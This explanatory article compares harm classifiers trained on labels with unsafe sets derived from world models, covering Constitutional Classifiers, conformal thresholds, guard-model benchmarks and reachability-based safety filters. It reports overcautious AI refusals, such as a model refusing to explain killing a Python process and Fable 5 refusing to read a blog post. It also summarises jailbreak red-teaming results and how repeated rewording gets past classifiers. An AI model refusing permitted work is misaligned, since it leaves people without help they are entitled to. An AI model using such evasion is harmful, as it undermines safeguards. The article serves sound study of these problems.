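# Learning what is unsafe directly versus deriving it from a model of the world

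## What is the difference between learning what is unsafe and deriving it?

Many AI systems run alongside a mechanism meant to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. A chatbot may have a filter that screens requests before the model answers them, and a self-driving car may have a routine that can override the steering or the brakes. Engineers build such mechanisms in two broad ways. In direct learning, they have people or other AI models label examples as safe or unsafe, then train a system to predict the labels of new cases. In derivation, they start with a model of what happens next and a definition of harm, and use both to work out which situations are unsafe.

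Direct learning is the usual choice for language models. Derivation has a longer history in control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and industrial robots. The two approaches have begun to overlap because language models now act as agents that spend money and operate machines. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking the content of such an agent's output is not enough, because what ultimately matters is what the output causes.

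### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. On a dry road, with braking of 8 m/s², that is 400/16 = 25 metres. Tyres grip less on a wet road, and with braking of 4 m/s² the distance is 50 metres. This doubling is realistic. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, the official British guidance, gives wet stopping distances as at least double the dry ones, and those on ice and snow as up to ten times the dry ones.

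Suppose a developer builds the car's safety check by direct learning, using thousands of approaches on dry roads, each with a speed, a gap and a label. At 20 m/s, a decent classifier will mark gaps under 25 metres as unsafe and longer ones as safe, which is close to the true boundary on dry roads. At the same speed on a wet road, it will still mark a 35-metre gap as safe, because similar cases in its training data were all labelled safe, but the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. Adding a wetness sensor does not help by itself, because its reading never varied during training and so the classifier could not learn how wetness should affect the answer. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system is trained or tested on and those it encounters in use.

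A developer who derives the check writes down the stopping relation and sets a to 4 when the road is wet. The required distance becomes 50 metres, and the check brakes the car because the gap is only 35 metres. Changing that one parameter updates the check for every speed and gap, without any wet-road crashes in the data.

The comparison so far has favoured derivation by assuming that somebody knew the figure of 4 m/s². If the only braking tests took place on a dry track, the formula would use 8 m/s² instead, the computed distance would be 25 metres, and the derived check would pass the 35-metre gap, as the classifier did. Labels do better here, because records of crashes on wet roads at that speed and gap would have exposed the error even if nobody understood tyres. They would also have reflected worn tread, heavy loads and spilt diesel, which the person writing the formula may never have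 thought to include. Both methods fail without the same fact about wet roads, but the classifier can get it from labelled outcomes, whereas the derivation needs it as a measured quantity.

A derivation can treat braking strength as an unknown instead of fixing it in advance, as Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. In one example, a train must stop before a given point on the track, and its actual acceleration is an unknown linear function of the acceleration the controller commands. A program that can override the controller assumes the weakest braking compatible with the measurements so far, and allows more as further measurements narrow the range. Applied to the car, if braking were known only to lie between 4 and 8 m/s², the required gap would be 50 metres until measurements ruled out the lower values, which is needlessly cautious on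 dry roads. The method also relies on assumptions that nobody checks while the train is running, here that the relation is linear and that the measurement noise follows a bell curve of known width.

The car also shows why the failure set should be distinguished from the unsafe set. The failure set contains the situations in which harm has already occurred, here contact with the obstacle. The unsafe set contains those from which harm can no longer be avoided. At 20 m/s on a dry road, 24 metres from the obstacle, the car has not hit anything, but if braking is its only option, the collision is already certain. The unsafe set always includes the failure set and is usually much larger. Control theorists define it in general by an equation over all the actions still available to the system. A camera can show that a car has hit something, but whether a collision is unavoidable depends on speed,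 grip and distance together, and a single image may not show any of these reliably.

### The parts of a safety mechanism

The stopping formula is a very small world model, meaning a description used to predict how a system and its environment change after an action. People use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that output actions as well as predictions, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Formulas that engineers write by hand serve the same purpose, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) count them as world models too in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

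The second ingredient of a derivation is a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable outcomes. For the car, it might be "never touch the obstacle". It can be a formula, a rule in plain language or even a trained classifier. Dalrymple and colleagues, who want the developers of high-risk AI to provide quantitative safety guarantees, point out that without a world model one can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that a given kind of request never gets a given kind of reply. Many of the properties people care about relate inputs to *outcomes*, and checking those requires some account of what the output will do. The third component of their scheme is the verifier, a procedure that checks whether a system satisfies its specification according to the world model.

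In a deployed product, the mechanism is often a guardrail, a check between an AI system and the world. A reactive guardrail judges what is visible now, such as the text of a request, while a predictive one first forecasts consequences. Pandya and colleagues point out that today's guardrails typically respond by refusing, which is not always safe. If an AI is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, blocking its next output causes the crash.

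Engineers use the word "assurance" for having good reason to believe that a system is safe, which is different from its being safe. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for the field, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. If a car with untested brakes never hits anything, it was safe, but nobody had assurance of that. A system can also have an argument for its safety and still be unsafe. The standard distinguishes a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. The derivation that uses 8 m/s² on a wet road is valid but unsound, because its arithmetic is correct but the braking figure is wrong. A classifier provides a different kind of grounds, its accuracy on test cases, which supports confidence only as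 far as new cases resemble those in the test.

### What people label and what the machine computes

Few working systems use only one of these approaches, so it is more useful to ask what people labelled or wrote down and what the machine computed from it. The table lists both for four ways of building the car's check.

| Mechanism | What people supply | What the machine computes | What a wet road requires |
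|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | Approaches labelled safe or unsafe | A score for the present approach | Labelled approaches on wet roads |
| Reward model | Ratings of how well the car drove | A score for driving, which then trains the driver | Rated drives on wet roads |
| Learned failure detector with a dynamics model | Images labelled collision or no collision; recordings of driving | The states from which a collision is unavoidable | Recordings of wet-road driving; the collision labels can stay |
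| Hand-written model with a formal specification | The stopping formula, a braking figure, the rule "no contact" | The required gap | A new braking figure |

A harm classifier is a model trained to score text, images or actions by how likely they are to be harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes one that screens requests before they reach a language model. Its developers started from a written policy of 46 headings and 2,940 subcategories and generated training examples from it. They paired each harmful subcategory with a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the intent. The finished classifier computes only a verdict and a category for the text it is given, so any reasoning about the consequences of answering happened earlier, when somebody wrote the policy.

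*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) includes two requests that are identical except for what is being printed. One asks which printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the other asks about stage money. They differ in harm because of what happens when someone tries to spend the notes. The label summarizes that difference, and the classifier learns which words go with which label. Wu and Wei study probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and note that every new model and every new area of harm requires new labels and retraining.

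A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to score behaviour, and developers then train another model to earn high scores. Like the harm classifier, it gets its standard for good and bad entirely from judgements, but training against its score is a search that can find behaviour no rater ever saw. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that most sources of data do not determine a unique reward function, even in unlimited quantity, and that a measure that matches people's judgements in ordinary situations can stop matching them once a system optimises for it. They still treat a learned reward as one possible safety specification, so a reward model can be learned directly from judgements and then used to derive what is unsafe.

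Another approach combines a learned failure detector with a learned dynamics model. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a simulated robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. The simulator labelled a state as a failure once a red block had tipped to within one radian of the ground plane, and the failure detector, a classifier, learned to recognise such states from camera images. A separate world model learned how scenes change when the arm moves. The researchers used both to compute the unsafe set. In one recorded sequence, the failure detector fired only at step 28, when the blocks were down. The computed unsafe set already included the state at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, even though no label had marked a half-tipped block as dangerous.

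Labels can also enter through perception alone. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attach a rule-based guard to a driving agent trained by imitation. The agent's neural network and radar supply the positions of obstacles. Several of the guard's rules then use a distance d and the car's deceleration a to calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop, the square root of 2ad, and brake the car if it is going faster. In the example, that speed for a gap of 35 metres is 23.7 m/s on a dry road and 16.7 m/s on a wet one. The guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent on a benchmark of rare driving situations. Its formulas can be inspected, but they give the wrong speed if the network misjudges the distance.

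At the opposite extreme from learning directly, nobody labels anything as safe or unsafe. In the simplest version of their train example, Feng and colleagues write the equations of motion by hand and add a one-line specification: the position x must never pass the end point e. The controller may accelerate only if the train could do so for a full control cycle and still brake in time. A formal proof then shows that, under these equations, the train never passes e, however many cycles the controller runs.

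Describing this as a spectrum simplifies a little, because knowledge of what happens and knowledge of what is harmful can come from different sources. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the two separately. Their scale for world models runs from no explicit model, where assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data, through opaque learned simulators to models verified against physical law. Their scale for specifications runs from none, through the intuitions of human judges and plain-language rules interpreted by an AI system, to complete formal statements of what people want. A developer could combine a hand-written physical model with a learned judgement of harm, or a learned world model with hand-written rules about harm.

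### Where the judgement of harm comes from

A world model can predict that a car will reach an obstacle at 11 m/s, but not whether that matters. The equation is the same for a cardboard box and a child, so somebody has to decide which is worth swerving for. Zhu's general framework has one function for how the world changes and another for how much reward each state and action earns, and it takes the reward function as given. Pandya and colleagues describe a shopping agent that must not ruin its user. A model of purchases predicts the user's bank balance, but a person chose to count any balance below the user's monthly cost of living as a failure.

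That choice can have serious consequences. In May 2026, for example, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles after an unoccupied one drove into a flooded stretch of road. According to recall documents that ABC7 News quoted in *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars might slow but not stop on faster roads when they detected a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. Whatever the software fault was, a stopping formula alone could not have determined whether the car should stop, because it only gives the distance at which to brake for a hazard. Someone must first decide that standing water is a hazard to stop for.

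Proposals for much more general guardrails also depend on people to specify what is unsafe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives upper bounds on the probability of harm from a set of competing theories of the world, and it defines harm as the violation of a safety specification that people provide. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would vet another system's actions by generating the plausible readings of a safety rule, then estimating the probability that an action violates at least one of them. The estimate is a forecast, but the readings depend on what people meant by the rule, which cannot be derived from physics.

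Derivation therefore changes the question people must answer, and how much this helps depends on the domain. People can easily tell from a picture whether a block has fallen over, but it is hard to judge whether a particular nudge will topple it, so it makes sense to have people label fallen blocks and to compute the effect of the nudge. Chatbot advice can't be divided up so conveniently. As Dalrymple and colleagues observe, whether a piece of advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and "harm" is vague enough that people disagree about some cases even when they know the outcome.

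## How does a classifier learn what is unsafe from labelled examples?

It is hard to compute whether a piece of advice will do harm, so chatbot developers mostly train a classifier to predict directly whether it is unsafe. They write down what they want to block, gather and label examples that should and should not be blocked, and adjust a model until its scores match the labels. Then they pick a score above which the system intervenes.

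### From a written policy to a score

The AI company Anthropic has published fairly detailed accounts of how it trains such classifiers for its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the rules restrict content such as help with purifying restricted chemicals, and allow content such as explanations of high-school chemistry. The researchers describe the rules on allowed content as essential for limiting needless refusals. Without them, most of the chemistry in the training examples would be harmful, and the classifier might learn to react to the subject itself.

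A language model without the usual refusal training writes requests for each category of the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates variants of these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another model generates further attacks, and Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless queries to reduce false alarms. Each synthetic example gets its label from the rule that prompted it, and a paraphrase keeps the label of the original, so nobody labels the examples one at a time.

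Training on attacks has a precedent outside chatbots. In 2022 the non-profit Redwood Research trained a classifier to recognise story continuations in which somebody gets injured. Redwood had people search for injuries the classifier missed, then trained the classifier on those too. The fictional injuries were a harmless stand-in for more serious failures.

The classifier turns each example into a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the label is "harmful". The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is harmful and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless. For an example labelled harmful, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the total loss, which measures only how well the classifier's estimates agree with the labels.

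Because chatbots send out an answer while they are still writing it, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score is a prediction about the complete answer. The loss adds up the cross-entropy at every position and includes a next-token prediction term, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

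### Choosing the threshold

How well a classifier performs depends a lot on where the developer sets that threshold. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, built a small detector of attacks on language models and graded it by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The same model scored 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because 0.65 was chosen as the best of several thresholds tried on the same 50 test prompts.

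Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold with a stated error rate. The developer runs the classifier on unsafe cases that were not used in training and sorts the scores. If there are 99 such cases and the permitted miss rate is 5 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and the system blocks anything that scores at or above it.

This is because a new unsafe case from the same source is equally likely to score in any of 100 positions relative to the other 99, from below all of them to above all of them. Five of those positions lie below the fifth-lowest score, so the chance of a miss is 5 in 100. This is true however the classifier works, so a poor classifier gets the same guarantee as a good one. But a poor classifier wrongly refuses more safe cases, because it gives some unsafe cases very low scores and the threshold has to drop to catch them.

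The 5 per cent miss rate is guaranteed only as an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have drawn. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between 2 and 10 per cent. With 99 cases, the lowest miss rate the developer can guarantee is 1 per cent. Guaranteeing 0.1 per cent would take 999 cases, which may be hard to find for a rare kind of harm.

Above all, the new case has to resemble the held-out ones. Strictly, all 100 cases must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. This is a reasonable assumption for a factory camera used to find cracked parts, as long as the supplier stays the same. It fails when someone keeps rewriting a request until one version gets through, because this selects for cases with unusually low scores.

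Anthropic mostly sets its thresholds by fixing the rate of false refusals rather than the miss rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrate most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with chatbots. Researchers must then attack the system to find the miss rate.

Developers care so much about small rates of false refusal because, when harm is rare, reducing them is almost the only way to make a classifier's alarms more reliable. In a made-up example, 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a classifier detects 95 per cent of them while refusing 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct. If it refused 0.38 per cent of harmless exchanges instead, it would raise about 3,800 false alarms,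 and only one alarm in 41 would be correct. Perfect detection would add just five true alarms in either case.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

The 0.38 per cent in that example comes from a study by Sharma and colleagues. They first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to people who could defeat it. They invited 405 participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts not used in its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

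In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described an exchange classifier, which judges the user's input and the model's output together. The first version of the classifier judged them separately, but many answers mean little without the question. "Yes, the second one" could be advice about wallpaper or about poisons. The exchange classifier was harder to defeat but needed about 50 per cent more compute.

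Two classifiers run in sequence to offset the extra computing. The first uses little computing to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which makes the decision. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without blocking harmless exchanges. In the first version, about 10 per cent of traffic reached the second stage. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cascade cut computing by a factor of 5.4.

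They reduce the computation further with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the language model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The guarded model has already computed those activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. They estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

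The labels used to train such a probe describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent question about laboratory glassware and only one goes on to something dangerous. One is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the shared opening gets a score of 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give a position more weight in the loss when the probe already assigns it a higher probability of being harmful. With the setting they used, a position rated 95 per cent likely to be harmful counts about 400 times as much as one rated at 5 per cent. The innocent opening can then keep its low score while adding almost nothing to the loss, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange increases the loss greatly. They also average the scores over 16 tokens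 so that a single odd word cannot trigger a refusal.

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system decides using a weighted sum of the probe's score and the score from a classifier built from a small Claude model. The table gives the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for this system and three others. A serious hole is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

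| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The refusal rate in the last row comes from a month in which the system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. Out of every million exchanges, it would have checked about 55,000 a second time and refused 500. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, and that the system needs roughly 1 per cent extra computation.

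The new design clearly accounts for the saving in computing, but not for most of the fall in refusals. The older design, when rebuilt for the comparison, already had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, and the lower-compute cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. The two headline figures also come from different models, policies and periods.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got all eight questions answered. They had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design. If the two systems were equally hard to break, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Experts have still bypassed some versions of these classifiers.

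False refusals return quickly when a developer becomes more cautious, as later figures from 2026 show. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it gave the model broader classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which hand a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. They triggered in just under 5 per cent of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers covered far more topics and, by design, caught most requests about biology and chemistry.

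Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this deliberate excess a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. SC Media reported that one user, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model refused even tasks like reading a blog post.

In August Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to spell out harmless uses, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but doesn't give a miss rate. For the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity, though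 it says the classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Public benchmarks can make it hard to tell whether a classifier does well only on cases like those in its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guard models, which are language models trained as harm classifiers. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0 per cent correctly, but it classified only 33.8 per cent of the new ones correctly. WildGuard-7B, from the research institute Allen AI, fell from 87.1 to 41.5 per cent. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2 to 49.7 per cent, but its lower starting score left less room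 to fall.

A change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts can partly explain drops like these. Roughly 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while all but 10 of the new ones counted as harmful, so a model that lets nearly everything through would do worse on the new set even if nothing in it were unfamiliar. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B comes close to this. It caught only about 22 per cent of harmful prompts overall, and the different mix accounts for almost all of its fall from 51.1 to 24.8 per cent. The mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Young's figures imply that it caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, a difference far larger than the new set's margin of error of about 8 points.

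Young suspects that some of the public prompts had leaked into the models' training data, but acknowledges that the test cannot prove it. Most of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly, whereas the new ones tend to sound like ordinary professional enquiries, so a classifier that had never seen any of the public prompts might still do worse on the new ones.

Two of the guard models also failed by answering requests instead of classifying them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 per cent of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1 per cent. Young hypothesises that training on safety labels had not fully overridden the behaviour of the general-purpose assistants from which developers had built these models.

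Neves and colleagues report an even larger drop for protectai-v2, a widely used detector. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from a benchmark that was new to it, where it caught none of the harmful ones. They take this as evidence of memorisation. That may be right, but the two tests also contain different kinds of prompts. The first contains injected instructions and jailbreaks, while the second consists largely of plain requests, half of them harmful. A detector built to catch injections and jailbreaks might miss harmful plain requests without having memorised anything.

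Their own detector fell from 0.92 to 0.714 on the same benchmark. That is only slightly better than the 0.667 it would score by calling every prompt an attack, since half the test prompts are harmful. The detector caught 85 per cent of the harmful prompts but also flagged 53 per cent of the harmless ones.

As in the wet road example, the detector improved more on unfamiliar prompts when it was given new cases than when extra effort went into the old ones. The first version scored 0.46 on data it had not seen. Adding more varied examples, with the same network, raised this to 0.87. Stronger measures against overfitting, applied to the same examples, added only 0.048, and training a later version for longer added 0.023.

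Careful testing can at least reveal the problem before release. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data, a stricter test than holding back some of each attacker's prompts.

### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

Even on familiar topics, a model can learn to react to how a request sounds rather than to the consequences of answering it. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) calls this consequence-blindness. In one example, a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program, because the request contains the word "kill".

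To measure the effect they built each test request from two sentences. A background sentence sets the tone, which can be alarming or innocuous, and a question sentence determines whether an answer would do harm. Crossing the two gives four kinds of request:

| | An answer would do harm | An answer would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming tone | Refuse; tone and outcome agree | Answer; the tone misleads |
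| Innocuous tone | Refuse; the tone misleads | Answer; tone and outcome agree |

The benchmark has 600 requests in 150 groups of four, covering 15 subjects from gene editing to lockpicking. Wu and colleagues ran it on 12 chat models rather than guard classifiers, but these models also learned when to refuse largely from labels and ratings.

No model did well on both kinds of request where tone and outcome conflict. Six models answered 17 to 22 per cent of the harmful requests that sounded innocuous, and refused 38 to 65 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. The other six refused only 5 to 27 per cent of these harmless requests but answered 57 to 84 per cent of the harmful ones.

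A model that is bad at judging outcomes, whatever the tone, could also produce these rates. A second experiment strengthens the charge of blindness. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, using only requests where tone and outcome agree, so a probe could have learned to follow either. On requests where they conflict, probes on the model's middle layers distinguished harmful outcomes from harmless ones almost perfectly, though accuracy fell in the later layers. The model apparently had the information but did not consistently use it in deciding whether to answer. This favours classifiers that read internal activity, at least for harms that show up there so clearly.

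To address this, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,000 examples in which a larger model reasons about the consequences of an answer before giving it. In Qwen2.5-7B, this cut harmful answers on the conflicting requests from 60.6 to 16.7 per cent, but raised needless refusals from 26.0 to 53.2 per cent.

Two comparisons help to explain the result. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with ordinary safety reasoning, without the emphasis on consequences, gave 19.5 per cent harmful answers and 55.0 per cent needless refusals. Removing the reasoning from those examples gave 14.8 and 68.8 per cent. So most of the drop in harmful answers came from further safety training of any kind, and reasoning of either kind mainly reduced needless refusals. Reasoning about consequences improved on ordinary safety reasoning by only two or three points on each measure. On a separate test of harmless requests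 containing alarming words, the Qwen model trained to reason about consequences answered 70.6 per cent, up from 65.6, while a Mistral model given the same training fell from 70.7 to 67.9.

Developers can also use training data to teach a classifier that a single word isn't enough to decide whether a text is unsafe. The permitted categories in Anthropic's constitution and the paired examples used to train HaloGuard both do this, but only for the distinctions that somebody thought to include.

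### Wrong and disputed labels

All of this assumes the labels are correct. Some will be wrong, such as the label on a synthetic "harmful" answer that is useless to anyone. A few wrong labels may do little damage in training, but they limit what a test can measure. If one in 200 supposedly harmless test requests is mislabelled, nobody can use the test to confirm that a classifier refuses only one harmless request in 2,000.

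Others are open to dispute. One of the new prompts that count as harmful in Young's study is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information. A trainer preparing a course for office staff might well ask the same question. Young reports that the annotators agreed almost perfectly, but people who share an assumption about the sender can agree and still be wrong. In other datasets, annotators disagree widely. Some of the misses in Young's study may be reasonable judgments of the text as written.

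Some biology requests are harder to classify. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A laboratory researcher and someone planning an attack could ask for help with either kind of work in the same words.

Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle categories includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. According to the policy, the legitimate case differs from the criminal one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. If the request does not contain that information, a legitimate request and a criminal one can have identical text but need different labels, and no amount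 of training data will let a classifier get both right from the text alone. Anthropic blocks the whole category until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. It has since started a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards.

Under the same policy, the correct label for a request can change even if the request doesn't. The policy restricts searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find, and treats searches that those models can already do as low-risk. A restricted request may therefore become low-risk once a competitor releases a better model. A classifier trained on the old labels would keep restricting that request until someone relabelled the examples and retrained the classifier.

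### Classifiers that read the policy when they run

Some newer classifiers avoid part of that delay by taking the policy as an input. OpenAI released one of these, gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights in October 2025. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, generates reasoning about how the policy applies, and outputs a verdict. A developer who wants to permit questions about vaccines can edit the policy and test the new wording the same day, whereas Anthropic's August revision took several weeks of rewriting, data generation and retraining. A company can also use the same model with different rules for a children's game and a medical forum.

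Labels play a smaller role when a model classifies content from a written policy. The model still needs training to follow policies, and the developer still needs labelled cases to check whether it applies a particular policy as intended. Vague rules are also a bigger problem for such a model, because it has only the policy's wording and must resolve each unclear case itself. When people label examples under a vague policy, their decisions settle some of what the wording leaves open, and a classifier trained on those examples learns from their decisions.

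Sharma and colleagues began with prompted classifiers, which are general models that get their instructions at run time, and tested them against outside attackers. They moved to trained classifiers because training let them correct weaknesses systematically and made each check take less compute. Neves and colleagues found mixed results for prompted models. On the benchmark of 200 unfamiliar prompts, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B beat every small trained detector, with F1 scores of 0.828 and 0.807. Two other prompted models of broadly similar size did badly. Phi-3 flagged 87 per cent of the harmless prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B caught only 28 per cent of the harmful ones. The general models were also roughly 400 times slower than Neves and colleagues' own detector on the same hardware. All four are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the differences between them are probably more informative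 than their scores.

The slow model's compute use matters less if it checks only a small part of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already uses a fast classifier to identify the topic, such as biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only when needed.

A policy-reading classifier can consider consequences if its policy asks it to, but what it knows about them comes from its general training, and nothing checks its reasoning against a separate model of the world. For example, a developer can write the vulnerability rule into the policy in one sentence, but the classifier can apply it correctly only if it also has up-to-date information about what other models can find. Some guard models also explicitly forecast what an agent's action will do.

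## How are unsafe situations derived from a model of the system?

Control engineers usually derive the unsafe set by reachability analysis. They start from the failure set and work backwards to find every situation from which the system can no longer avoid failure. When nobody can write equations for the whole system, such as a software company and its staff, safety engineers use diagrams and structured questions to identify unsafe situations instead.

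### Working backwards from failure

Nakamura and colleagues, whose robot arm lifted a block from between two others, give the central equation in this form:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

Here s is the state, which is everything the model tracks at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The letter a is an action, and f is the world model, so f(s, a) is the state that follows if the system takes action a in state s. The margin ℓ(s) measures how far the state is from failure and is negative once harm has occurred, so the failure set is all states where ℓ(s) is below zero. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it always picks the best action. The equation takes a maximum over actions because the system chooses its actions. It takes the minimum with ℓ(s) because one moment of failure makes the outcome unsafe, even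 if everything goes well afterwards.

To compute V, a program first sets it equal to ℓ for every state, then repeatedly applies the equation to all the states. After one round V accounts for the next step, after two rounds for the next two steps, and so on. If V(s) is below zero after some number of rounds, every possible sequence of that many actions from s passes through the failure set, so failure is unavoidable if the model is right. The program has to start from ℓ because the equation has other solutions. For example, a table with the same sufficiently negative number for every state also satisfies the equation, but it would label every state unsafe, even that of a parked car.

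For example, a vehicle moves along a row of cells towards an obstacle. At each step it either keeps its speed or reduces it by one, then moves forward by its new speed. The state consists of the speed and the number of free cells ahead. The margin ℓ is that number of cells, and the vehicle has hit the obstacle if ℓ is −1 or less.

At speed 3 with two free cells, the vehicle can brake to speed 2, which uses up both cells. It then brakes to speed 1 and moves one more cell, into the obstacle. If it kept its speed, it would crash sooner. The program gets the same result in two rounds. V for this state starts at 2, drops to 0 and then to −1, where it stays. With three free cells, the vehicle brakes to speed 2, leaving one cell, then to speed 1, leaving none, and then stops. V is 0, so the vehicle just avoids the obstacle.

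A vehicle braking as hard as it can from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, and V is the gap minus that number. The vehicle needs 3 free cells at speed 3 and 10 at speed 5.

### Overriding an action

A safety filter is a program that monitors a robot or vehicle and changes its planned action when that action would lead to failure. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for motor racing, lists reachability as one of several ways to build one. A filter needs a test for when to intervene and a replacement action, and V supplies both.

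Suppose the vehicle is at speed 3 with five free cells, and its driver, a person or a neural network, tries to keep that speed. Keeping it would leave two free cells at speed 3, where V is −1, so the filter brakes instead. That leaves three free cells at speed 2, where V is 2. With six free cells, the filter would have let the driver keep speed 3 for one more step, then braked at every step until the vehicle stopped.

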